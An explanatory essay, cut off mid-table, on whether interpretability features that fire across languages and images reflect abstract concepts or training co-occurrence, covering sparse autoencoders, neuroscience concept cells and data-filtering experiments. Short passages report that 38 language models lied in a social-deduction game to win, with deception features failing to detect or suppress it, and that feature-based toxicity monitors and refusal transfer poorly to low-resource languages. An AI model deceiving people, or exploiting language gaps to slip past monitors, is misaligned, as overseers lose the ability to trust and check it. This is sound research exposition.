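# Do features that fire across languages and images show abstraction, or only what occurred together in training data?

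## What is being claimed when a feature is called multilingual or multimodal?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, often by breaking its internal activity down into *features*, patterns that researchers can match to something recognisable, such as a city, a tone of voice or a bug in a program. Researchers call a feature multilingual if it responds to the same thing in several languages, such as English, French and Chinese, and multimodal if it responds to the same thing in different media, such as a sentence and a photograph. They often read such features as evidence that the model contains an abstract concept that stays the same whatever language, script, wording or medium the input comes in. This reading is the *invariance claim*. However, models learn from data in which originals sit beside their translations and pictures beside their captions, so a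 feature might respond to both versions of a thing only because they so often appeared together.

### From activations to features

A large language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and predicts the next token. Models that accept images typically cut them into small patches and process the patches in much the same way. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model holds a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers, called *activations*, encode what the model has computed so far about the token and its context.

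The individual units of a network, its *neurons*, don't correspond well to single meanings. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) examined 50 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is that a model has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a *direction*, a fixed mixture of many activations. Here, a *feature* is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. It *fires* on a token when its own activation there is above zero.

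The standard tool for finding such directions is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. The set as a whole is its *dictionary*. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the encoder takes the activations for one token and computes how strongly each feature is present:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

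Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of feature number $i$. The encoder multiplies each activation by a learned weight from the list $\mathbf{w}^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$, adds up the products, and adds a learned offset $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$. ReLU turns any negative result into zero, so most features stay silent on most tokens. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features that fired:

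$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{c}$$

The rebuilt list is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the number of features is $F$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned constant. Training adjusts all the weights and offsets to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\right]$$

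The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over the training activations, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to how strongly each feature fires, and $\lambda$ (5 in these runs) sets its weight. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making $f_i$ tiny and $\mathbf{d}_i$ correspondingly long.

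The loss used to train the dictionary rewards directions that help to reconstruct activations from few features, and it does not refer to meaning or language. A direction that reflects a pattern in the training data can help as much as one that represents a concept. The reconstruction is also incomplete. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

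### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known example of the invariance claim is a feature in that largest dictionary that fires most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly on similar bridges and other tourist sights. For each feature they discussed, Templeton and colleagues showed excerpts from the 20 texts that activated it most. All five excerpts for the bridge feature are in English and contain the bridge's English name.

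Most of the evidence that the feature means what its label suggests concerns *specificity*, which is whether the bridge is really there when the feature fires. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 cases of the feature firing, drawn from the text on which they had trained the dictionary. A rating of 0 meant that the label was irrelevant to the text, 1 that it was vaguely related or related only to distant words, 2 that it fitted loosely, and 3 that it cleanly identified the words on which the feature fired. Strong activations scored high, and the scores fell as the activations weakened.

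The invariance claim also requires the converse, that a feature for the bridge fires whenever a text is about the bridge, in any language. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to measure this *sensitivity*, because it is hard to produce text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in other languages and deleted any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary on each of the six sentences they published, which were in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek.

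The result is striking for a dictionary of 34 million features, and chance cannot explain it. But it comes from six opening sentences of one encyclopedia entry, about a landmark with a famous name. The Japanese, Korean and Greek versions spell out the English sounds "golden gate" in their own scripts, so traces of the English remained after the English text was deleted.

The feature is called multimodal because it also fires on pictures of the bridge. The paper's abstract says this happens "despite text-only training", which is easy to misread because only the autoencoder was trained on text alone. Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images, and its training had already connected pictures with words. The observation therefore shows that the autoencoder did not create the link, but not how the model learned it. Because the model is proprietary, outsiders cannot search its training data for captioned photographs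 of the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues also set the feature to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature affects what the model writes, but this does not show that it has the same effect in Greek as in English.

The researchers tested their interpretation of another feature, which fires on errors in computer code, more thoroughly. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, two quite different languages. It did not fire on the same misspelling in ordinary English prose, but it did fire on division by zero in Python. These results rule out "typo" as the feature's meaning. The same paper reports that features for ordinary Python syntax also fired on Java, a related language, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. The code-error feature was the only concrete case the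 researchers had found of a code feature that spans many programming languages.

Researchers have since made similar claims about newer models. The October 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, describes a feature that fires on the eyes of a face drawn in keyboard characters, on the circles that represent eyes in SVG (a code format for drawings), and on prose about eyes in several languages. The researchers found such features in models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

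### The translated paragraphs

A single feature doesn't show how common sharing is. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. A cross-layer transcoder is related to a sparse autoencoder, and its features stand in for the model's neurons across all its layers.

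The researchers started with one task, giving the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. By their account, shared features for smallness and for opposites lead to shared features for largeness, while separate features track the language and select the right word. Of the 27 features in the groups they called multilingual, 20 fired on all three prompts. Only 10 influenced the answer enough to remain in all three causal diagrams after the researchers removed components that contributed little. A feature that fires in all three languages may therefore not have much influence on the answer in all three. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats the antonym task in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using neurons instead of features. It reports hundreds of neurons that strongly encode the language and tens that encode the concept.

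To get beyond hand-picked prompts, Lindsey and colleagues assembled paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each version they recorded every feature that fired anywhere in the text. They then compared the versions by *Jaccard overlap*, also called intersection over union. If $A$ is the set of features that fire on one text and $B$ the set that fire on the other, then

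$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of features that fire on both, divided by the number that fire on at least one. An invented dictionary of five features shows how it behaves.

| What the feature responds to | English paragraph about a bridge | Its French translation | Unrelated French recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | fires | silent | silent |
| Bridges | fires | fires | silent |
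| Ends of sentences | fires | fires | fires |
| French text | silent | fires | fires |
| Cooking | silent | silent | fires |

Four features fire on the English paragraph or its translation, and two of them fire on both, so the overlap is 0.5. Five fire on the English paragraph or the recipe, and one of them fires on both, so the overlap is 0.2. Unrelated texts can overlap like this because some features fire on nearly any text. Lindsey and colleagues therefore also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages. Only overlap above this baseline can come from the content.

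Translations shared more features than unrelated paragraphs did. The excess was small in the first and last layers, which deal with the words of a particular language, and largest in the middle layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than a smaller, 18-layer model did, and the gap was widest for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, pairs without a common alphabet. Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), put Haiku's proportion of shared features at more than twice the smaller model's and presented this as evidence of "conceptual universality", a space of meanings in which thinking can happen before the model puts it into a particular language.

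The overlap between languages is modest in absolute terms. The overlap chart in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* has an axis marked only up to 0.3, so even in the middle layers, most of the features that fire on a paragraph or its translation do not fire on both. The measure is also crude, because a feature that fires weakly once counts as much as one that dominates the paragraph. Anthropic's September 2025 *Circuits Updates* also reported that overlap rises with the length of the text. The bigger model's greater overlap fits the idea that scale brings abstraction, but a bigger model can also learn more of the pairings in its training data.

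### Why the training data cast doubt

Three kinds of training data are relevant here. *Parallel data* is text paired with its translation, such as the proceedings of a multilingual parliament or a phrasebook. *Code-switching* is the use of two or more languages in one text or conversation without translating between them, as when a message starts in Spanish and ends in English. *Captioned images* are pictures paired with text that describes them, and there are huge numbers of them on the web.

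Paired training data makes one form of expression useful for predicting another. If a phrasebook prints an English sentence with the French below it, the English line is the best available guide to the French one, and a model trained to predict text will learn to use it. The model may then acquire a direction that is active for both "bridge" and "pont" only because the words appeared together, with nothing else connecting them inside the model. This feature would fire on both words just as a feature for an abstract concept would, so the firing alone could not distinguish the two. The difference would show on inputs that the data never paired, such as text in a language with few translations or an unusual wording. Translations may also be how a model arrives at a real shared concept, so finding parallel data in the training set does not refute the claim that a feature is invariant across forms,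 though shared firing alone cannot establish it.

### What hangs on the answer

If a feature fires on dangerous or abusive content, an operator can use it to monitor a model for that content. If the feature is truly independent of language, a monitor built in English will work in every language. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, tests this on two of those models. For each language, the researchers took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and picked the few features whose firing rates differed most between the two sets. They flagged a new text if any of these features fired anywhere in it, at any strength above zero. In English, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.

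The features chosen in English also worked well on Russian and French, but less well on Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. When the team chose toxicity features separately in each language, the lists for European languages had the highest Jaccard overlap, and the lists for distant pairs of languages had much less. A developer who had tested the English monitor only in French would have been far too confident in it.

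Research on how models handle harmful requests gives similar results. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds that harmful prompts in languages with little training data connect only weakly to the representation of harm that safety training built in English, though its evidence is correlational. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models, features for harmless requests depend more on the language than features for harmful requests do, so refusal transfers between languages less easily than harm detection does.

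Another question is whether a feature's label names a concept at all. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined what such features do while a model is lying. They had 38 models play a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and wins most easily by denying it, and every model lied at least once. In a published feature dictionary for Google's Gemma models, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate during most of the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned deception-related features down as far as the tool allowed, and the model kept lying, whereas turning down features for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas. They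 call these results preliminary and leave open whether the labels are wrong or the dictionaries lack a feature for strategic lying.

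## What else could make one feature fire on both versions?

Suppose a feature fires on both the English word "bridge" and the French "pont". The model may infer from either word that the text is about a bridge, then use that result the same way regardless of the language. This is the *shared-concept explanation*, and the invariance claim depends on it. Two other explanations also fit the observation.

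The feature could be an *either-or feature*, which responds to "bridge" and "pont" as separately learned patterns that have nothing else in common inside the model. Individual neurons often behave like this. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. That neuron is unlikely to be mistaken for a concept, because dog noses and metal poles are unrelated. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the clearest case, in which a neuron combines two inputs that are statistically independent and do not interact in the process that generates the data. Such a neuron is *polysemantic*, meaning that it carries several unrelated meanings.

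Translations never offer such a clear case. "Bridge" and "pont" mean the same thing to a human reader, so a feature that only detects the two words looks like a feature for bridges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines polysemanticity as requiring two distinct concepts, but a researcher with a pair of translations does not yet know whether the model has one concept or two.

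The remaining possibility is that both versions contain a *common cue* besides the concept itself, such as a name, a number, punctuation or a format. The English sound of the name could be such a cue in only three of the six Wikipedia sentences about the Golden Gate Bridge. San Francisco could be another cue, because the Chinese and Russian sentences name the city, and Templeton and colleagues noticed that the feature appears to fire weakly on the city's other landmarks.

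The explanations all fit the sentences that led researchers to the feature, but they lead to different predictions about new sentences. In the invented example below, both original sentences happen to give the bridge's length in metres, so the feature might be firing on the length.

| New input | Shared concept | Either-or ("bridge" or "pont") | Common cue (a length in metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
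| "Stone arches carry the road across the river" | fires | silent | silent |
| The word for a bridge in a language that the training data never paired with English or French | fires | silent | silent |
| "Pont" in its other sense, the deck of a ship | silent | fires | silent |
| "The swimming pool is 50 metres long" | silent | silent | fires |

Real results will be less tidy than the table. A model that has read little Amharic may fail to work out that an Amharic sentence is about a bridge, and the feature would then not fire because the model's Amharic is poor. The dictionary can also keep a feature from firing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe *feature absorption*, in which a feature that appears to track cities in the United States does not fire on New York and Detroit because narrower features for those two cities fire instead. Firing can mislead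 too, since an either-or feature with patterns from forty languages would pass most tests a researcher thought to run. One feature may also mix the explanations. For instance, it could track a real concept across European languages but have only an isolated link to one Chinese word.

### How the link arose and what the feature responds to now

A feature can be abstract and also come from co-occurrence in the training data, though people often present these as rival accounts. Co-occurrence would explain how the feature arose, while abstraction describes what it responds to now and how the model uses it.

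The *distributional hypothesis* gives one reason to expect this. In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. A model trained only on text can learn what words mean only from patterns of occurrence, so if learning from those patterns ruled out abstraction, the model could have no abstract concepts at all. Under this hypothesis, "bridge" and "viaduct" can acquire similar representations even if no sentence contains both, because both appear near "river" and "railway".

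Recordings from human brains give another reason. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start, and researchers can use the same electrodes to record units, which are single neurons or small clusters of neurons. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units from a region important for memory in eight patients. They found that 132 units responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. Eight also responded to a written name.

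One unit in a patient's brain fired on photographs of the actress Halle Berry, on a drawing of her and on her written name. It fired on pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not on pictures of someone else as Catwoman. A face and a written name share no visual pattern, so the patient must have learned that they belong together. Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that such responses probably arise from encountering different pictures and words associated with the same person. Few people would say that learning by association makes the unit's response any less about Halle Berry.

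Later research found more neurons of this kind, which neuroscientists call *concept cells*. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, report that these cells also fire when a computer voice speaks the name. But most neurons that respond to a picture do not respond to the name. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 314 units that each responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and only 86 of them also responded to the written name.

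Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, recorded neurons while patients learned new associations. They looked for units that responded to one picture, such as a person, but not to another, such as a landmark. They then showed the patient a composite image of that person in front of that landmark. One patient had a neuron that fired about 13 times a second at a picture of a relative and 3.6 times a second at the Eiffel Tower, no more than its background rate. After the patient had seen the composite once, the neuron's average rate for the tower alone rose to 7.6 times a second. Of 51 units that responded to pictures before learning, 21 began to fire at the associated picture, and their response to it grew more than their response to the other pictures did.

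### Association without a concept

The experiment by Ison and colleagues supports the view that neurons can acquire new triggers by association. It also shows why we can't assume co-occurrence is harmless. The neuron now responds to both a relative and the Eiffel Tower because the patient saw them together, though no ordinary concept covers both. Its average response to the other landmarks in the experiment did not rise. The link may well help the patient remember an event, but it connects only those two things.

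Links of this kind seem to be common. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) found that when a neuron in this region responds to more than one person or place, the patient usually associates them with each other. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* gives the example of a neuron famous for responding to the actress Jennifer Aniston, which also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. According to *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, most neurons that respond to several such items show no difference in activity between them. Someone who saw only the firing of one of these neurons could not tell which item was on the screen, or whether the neuron stood for one thing or several.

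Shared cues also make the brain recordings harder to interpret. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron that fired on the smell of liquorice, a picture of it and the written word. It also fired on the smell of anise, which liquorice sweets often contain. The neuron might respond to liquorice and anything the patient associates with it, or it might respond to both smells because they share an ingredient.

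Association can produce a concept, or only a link that fails on anything outside the original pairing. Testing unfamiliar items is the only way to tell which was learned, because a concept and a link give the same results on items the learner met together. *A Shared Neural Mechanism for Abstract Grammatical Computations across Languages in Bilinguals* reports that Spanish–English bilinguals use one network of brain areas in both languages when they change a word's form to suit the grammar. The shared pattern of activity reportedly extends to novel words, with which the participants could not have learned any association. For the same reason, a French translation that appears in thousands of phrasebooks is a poor test of whether a language model has learned a concept.

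### The disjunction problem

Philosophers have long argued about the same ambiguity in mental states. The simplest causal theory of meaning holds that a mental state means whatever causes it, so a state that dogs cause means "dog". But a fox in poor light may cause the same state. On this theory the state means "dog or fox", and a person who takes the fox for a dog has made no mistake. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), Fodor argued that causal theories in general have trouble explaining how a representation could be false. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the logical term for an "or" statement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports no agreed solution. A feature that fires on "bridge" and "pont" raises the same question, because its firing is consistent with both "bridge" and "the word *bridge* or the word *pont*".

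In the study by Quian Quiroga and colleagues, one unit fired on pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and a Baha'i temple. The unit probably stood for the opera house, not for either of two buildings, because the patient had mistakenly identified the temple as the Sydney Opera House and the unit also fired on the words "Sydney Opera". The researchers could draw this conclusion only because they knew what the patient took the temple to be.

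The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that learning settles what a state means. While someone learns the concept of a dog, a teacher makes sure that only real dogs trigger the state. After the lesson, the state's function is to indicate dogs, so it is an error if a fox triggers it. Fodor objected that if the learner had seen a fox just before the lesson ended, the fox would have triggered the state too. The lesson therefore fits "dog or fox" as well as it fits "dog". The same objection applies to a language model. Even if every relevant sentence in the training data was about a bridge, those sentences would fit a list of words for bridges as well as they fit the concept of a bridge.

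In Fodor's own proposal, some links depend on others. Foxes trigger the dog state only because dogs do, so foxes would stop triggering it if dogs did, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped. He insisted that the dependence must hold now, and the encyclopedia uses Pavlov's dogs to show why. The bell makes the dog salivate only because food once did, but that history does not turn salivation into a thought about food. Likewise, a feature's response to French may exist because of English text, yet be quite separate from its response to English in the finished model. An account of how the French response arose would not reveal whether the two are separate.

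Dretske returned to the problem in 1986 with an argument that treats association as evidence for a concept. Garson explains it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* with the example of a kangaroo rat that can detect rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. The rat's internal alarm cannot mean the sight alone or the sound alone, because either one sets it off. It might still mean "this sight or that sound", unless the rat can also learn new signs of a snake, such as a smell. In that case, no fixed list of sights, sounds and smells captures what the alarm responds to over time, and the only thing all the triggers have in common is the snake.

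The weights of a trained model usually stay fixed while people use it, so its features do not gain permanent new triggers in this way. A prompt can still introduce temporary ones. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on `bar` when the code defined `bar` as addition, but not when the code defined it as multiplication. They also wrote two programs that each contained an adding function and a multiplying function. The feature fired on `bar` where `bar` called the adding function, but not where it called the multiplying one. Neither a memorised link between "bar" and addition nor the mere presence of a plus sign can explain this. When the researchers forced the feature on while the model read a function that multiplies, the model gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2. This is good evidence that the feature stands for addition, at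 least within the short programs they tried, but it does not show whether features carry over between human languages.

A feature's effect on the model's answer matters as much as when it fires. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the disjunction problem to machine learning and argue that correlation between an internal state and something in the world cannot determine what the state represents. They look instead to how the rest of the system uses the state. On this view, a feature that fires on both "bridge" and "pont" counts as a shared concept only if later layers use it for the same purpose in both languages.

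### Two places where co-occurrence can enter

Words such as "bridge" and "pont" can occur together in the model's training data or in the separate, usually smaller body of text on which researchers train the dictionary. Co-occurrence in the model's data could teach the model to represent both words in the same way. Co-occurrence in the dictionary's data could produce a single feature for both words even though the model represents them differently, and the apparent concept would then be an artefact of the dictionary.

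A small calculation shows when this would happen. Suppose the model represents the English word with a direction $\mathbf{u}$ and the French word with a direction $\mathbf{v}$. The two directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and each has strength 1 whenever it is active. As before, the dictionary's training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sparsity penalty.

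If the two directions are always active together, the activations are always $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. Two separate features, each with strength 1, rebuild this exactly, at a penalty of $1+1=2$. A single merged feature can point halfway between them:

$$\mathbf{m} = \frac{\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$ is the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, so its length is $\sqrt{2}$. The merged feature rebuilds it exactly with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, at a penalty of about 1.41. Neither solution leaves any error, so training favours the merged feature for its lower penalty, however small $\lambda$ is.

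If the directions are never active together, the activations are either $\mathbf{u}$ or $\mathbf{v}$. Separate features rebuild each one exactly, at a penalty of 1. The closest that the merged feature can come to $\mathbf{u}$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})$, which leaves an error every time:

$$\left\|\mathbf{u}-\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v})\right\|^2 = \left\|\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{u}-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{v}\right\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{4} = 0.5$$

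| | Two separate features | One merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| Always active together | error 0, penalty 2 | error 0, penalty 1.41 |
| Never active together | error 0, penalty 1 | error 0.5, penalty 0.71 |

In the bottom row, merging saves 0.29 units of penalty and adds 0.5 units of error, so on these figures it pays only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7. Even this is generous to merging, because a heavy penalty also makes training shrink the strengths of the features. With each strength at its best value and $\lambda = 1$, separate features give a loss of 0.75 and the merged feature a loss of about 0.96, and no value of $\lambda$ makes the merged feature the better choice. (The $\lambda$ of 5 that Templeton and colleagues used is not comparable, because they had rescaled the activations to a much greater length.)

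Most text is in one language, so if the model had separate directions for "bridge" and "pont", they would rarely be active at the same time. A dictionary with enough features should then learn a separate feature for each. If one feature fires strongly on both words, the most likely reason is that the model itself uses a shared direction for them.

The dictionary processes activations one token at a time, so two words count as co-occurring only if the directions for both are active on the same token. This could happen in a phrasebook, where the model may still represent "bridge" when it reaches "pont". Bilingual documents in the dictionary's training text are therefore the main place to look for this kind of merging.

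The calculation assumes that the dictionary has room for both features. Chanin and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. In their simplest experiment, a dictionary with a single feature had to reconstruct two perpendicular directions, again with length and strength 1. One direction was active 20% of the time when the other was present and 10% of the time when it was absent. With a low sparsity penalty, the single feature became a mixture of the two. Either a higher penalty or a second feature prevented the mixing. Real models almost certainly have more things to represent than the dictionary has features. To measure the effect there, they added 64 features to a trained dictionary, continued the training, and checked whether the old features changed along the directions of the new ones, as they would if they had been carrying part of the new features' content. For Gemma 2 2B, a small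 open model from Google, the effect fell sharply as the dictionary grew from 128 features to 65,536, but it appeared in every dictionary.

However, having too few features does not always make one feature fire on both translations. When Chanin and colleagues made the two directions less likely to be active together than apart, the single feature included a negative component of the second direction. Words from different languages have roughly this relationship in mostly monolingual text, so a dictionary with too few features might make a feature for "bridge" less likely to fire on "pont".

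Real directions are also rarely at exact right angles. If $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, the merged feature's error is $(1-c)/2$. This is 0.5 at right angles but only 0.1 at a cosine of 0.8, where a dictionary of limited size may reduce its loss more by using the second feature for something else. One feature for both words then indicates that the model's two directions are similar, but they may still differ in ways that later layers use. Weak firing is even weaker evidence, because a feature that points mostly along $\mathbf{u}$ and slightly along $\mathbf{v}$ can be above zero on both words.

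Finally, the calculation can rule out only the dictionary as the cause of the shared feature. Even if the model itself uses one direction for both words, that direction may still be an either-or link or a common cue.

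## Do shared representations survive when translated and mixed-language text is removed?

A model might use one direction for "bridge" and "pont" only because the two words often appeared in the same documents. If so, a model trained without such documents should represent the words separately. Researchers can check this by training one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with every document that contains two languages removed. Such experiments are expensive, and much of the earlier evidence comes from audits of existing training data.

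### How much bilingual text models read

Even training sets that developers describe as English contain other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language classifier over six collections of "English" text. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. One of them, C4, contained foreign text even though its makers had used a classifier to remove it. The researchers then read 200 flagged lines from each collection. Most were entirely in another language, some mixed it with English, and a few gave a translation. They concluded that removing all foreign text from a large web collection is probably impossible.

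The best-known audit is of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters whose developers had not deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for training text that combined English with any of 44 other languages. They divided the text into *instances*, each a document or piece of a document up to 2,048 tokens long, the most that PaLM processed at once in training. They classed an instance as bilingual if it had a long enough run of tokens in each of two languages, and 1.4% of instances qualified. They then used a separate model to search the bilingual instances for pairs of sentences that were translations of each other. They found more than 30 million pairs, with at least one in 0.34% of all instances.

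Translations made up a minority of the bilingual text. Of 100 English-French instances the researchers read, 20 contained translations and another 20 contained related material, such as a paraphrase or summary. In 24, unrelated text in the two languages appeared on the same web page. In 21, names or publications were cited in their original language. Another 10 were code-switching, and 5 were errors by the language tagger.

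The audit also found that languages with more monolingual text in PaLM's training data tended to have more translations, with a correlation of 0.94. Comparing languages within a finished model therefore reveals little about the effect of translations. If PaLM handles French better than Khmer, the reason could be the amount of French text or the number of French translations, and separating the two requires training on altered data.

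Briakou and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters after replacing the text that contained translations, about 0.5% of the total, with other bilingual text. They measured the effect with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with the number of words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. On translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, without worked examples in the prompt, the 1-billion-parameter model fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while the 8-billion-parameter model fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Another 8-billion-parameter model, trained only on text that the tagger had classified as English, still scored 17.3. It could translate only from languages in the Latin alphabet, and the researchers suspect that it benefited from similar spelling and from foreign text that their filters had missed.

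These scores measure what a model can write. A model might represent "bridge" and "pont" in the same way and still translate poorly on request, so researchers also need to examine its internal representations.

### Training without mixed-language documents

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined both the models' output and their internal representations. They paired 60 billion tokens of English with the same amount of French, German and Spanish in turn, all from the public web collections FineWeb-Edu and FineWeb2. They then searched each pair for documents containing both languages.

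A classifier first estimated how likely each sentence was to be in each language. The researchers averaged these estimates over the document and gave longer sentences more weight:

$$P_{\text{doc}}^{\text{lang}} = \frac{\sum_i l_i\, p_i^{\text{lang}}}{\sum_i l_i}$$

Here $p_i^{\text{lang}}$ is the classifier's confidence that sentence $i$ is in the language, and $l_i$ is the length of the sentence. The researchers rescaled the values for the two languages to add up to 1. From the resulting shares, $a$ and $b$, they computed the document's *entropy*:

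$$H = -(a \log a + b \log b)$$

Entropy is zero if a document is all in one language and highest if its languages have equal shares. Any document with entropy above 0.1 became a candidate for removal.

Take an invented page of 50 equally long sentences, each of which the classifier identifies with complete confidence. If 45 are in English and 5 in French, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

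$$H = -(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33$$

and the filter catches the page. If 49 are in English and only one is in French, the entropy is about 0.098 and the page passes as monolingual. The filter therefore lets through pages that are up to about 2% French. It would also tend to miss a single foreign word inside an English sentence, such as "a bridge (*pont* in French)", because the classifier scores whole sentences. Yet a phrase like this is an ideal opportunity to learn that the two words go together.

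About 5% of the text passed to a second stage, where Llama 3.3 70B checked whether each candidate was bilingual. It confirmed that about 2% of the whole collection was bilingual and sorted these documents into three types.

| Type | Share of bilingual documents | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 14% | thesis abstracts in two languages, online dictionaries, translated Airbnb listings |
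| Code-switching | 72% | Pinterest pages, forum discussions, articles with foreign quotations |
| Miscellaneous | 14% | menus, advertisements or error messages in another language |

The parallel documents make up only about 0.3% of the collection, close to the proportion of PaLM's training instances that contained a translation. The code-switching category is broader than the term usually means, since it includes English articles with a French quotation.

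Shao and colleagues trained twelve models of 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, four for each of three language pairs. For each pair, they trained one model on the full collection, one on the collection without the bilingual documents, and two on the filtered collection with some documents put back, the parallel ones for one model and the code-switching ones for the other.

| Training text | Average BLEU |
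|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No bilingual documents | 9.8 |
| Parallel documents put back | 20.2 |
| Code-switching documents put back | 12.4 |

(In the last three rows, the paper's scores for individual translation directions average slightly higher, at 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8, but the pattern is the same.) Translation therefore depends heavily on a tiny part of the data. Code-switching documents did not improve the German scores, but nearly doubled the score for Spanish into English, from 8.3 to 16.0.

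Part of the drop came from failures to translate at all. In 1,000 attempts to translate English into German, the model trained without bilingual documents wrote German only 43.6% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the model trained on all the data. Otherwise, it mostly repeated the English. Even when it did write German, its BLEU score was 7.7, compared with 17.4 for the other model. It tended to keep the general meaning but lose details. For example, it translated "kids" as "Familie" ("family").

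The researchers measured the models' *retrieval precision*, the share of sentences or words for which the closest internal representation in the other language is that of the correct translation. They used 3,000 sentence pairs and 2,000 word pairs.

| Layer | Sentences, all text | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, all text | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
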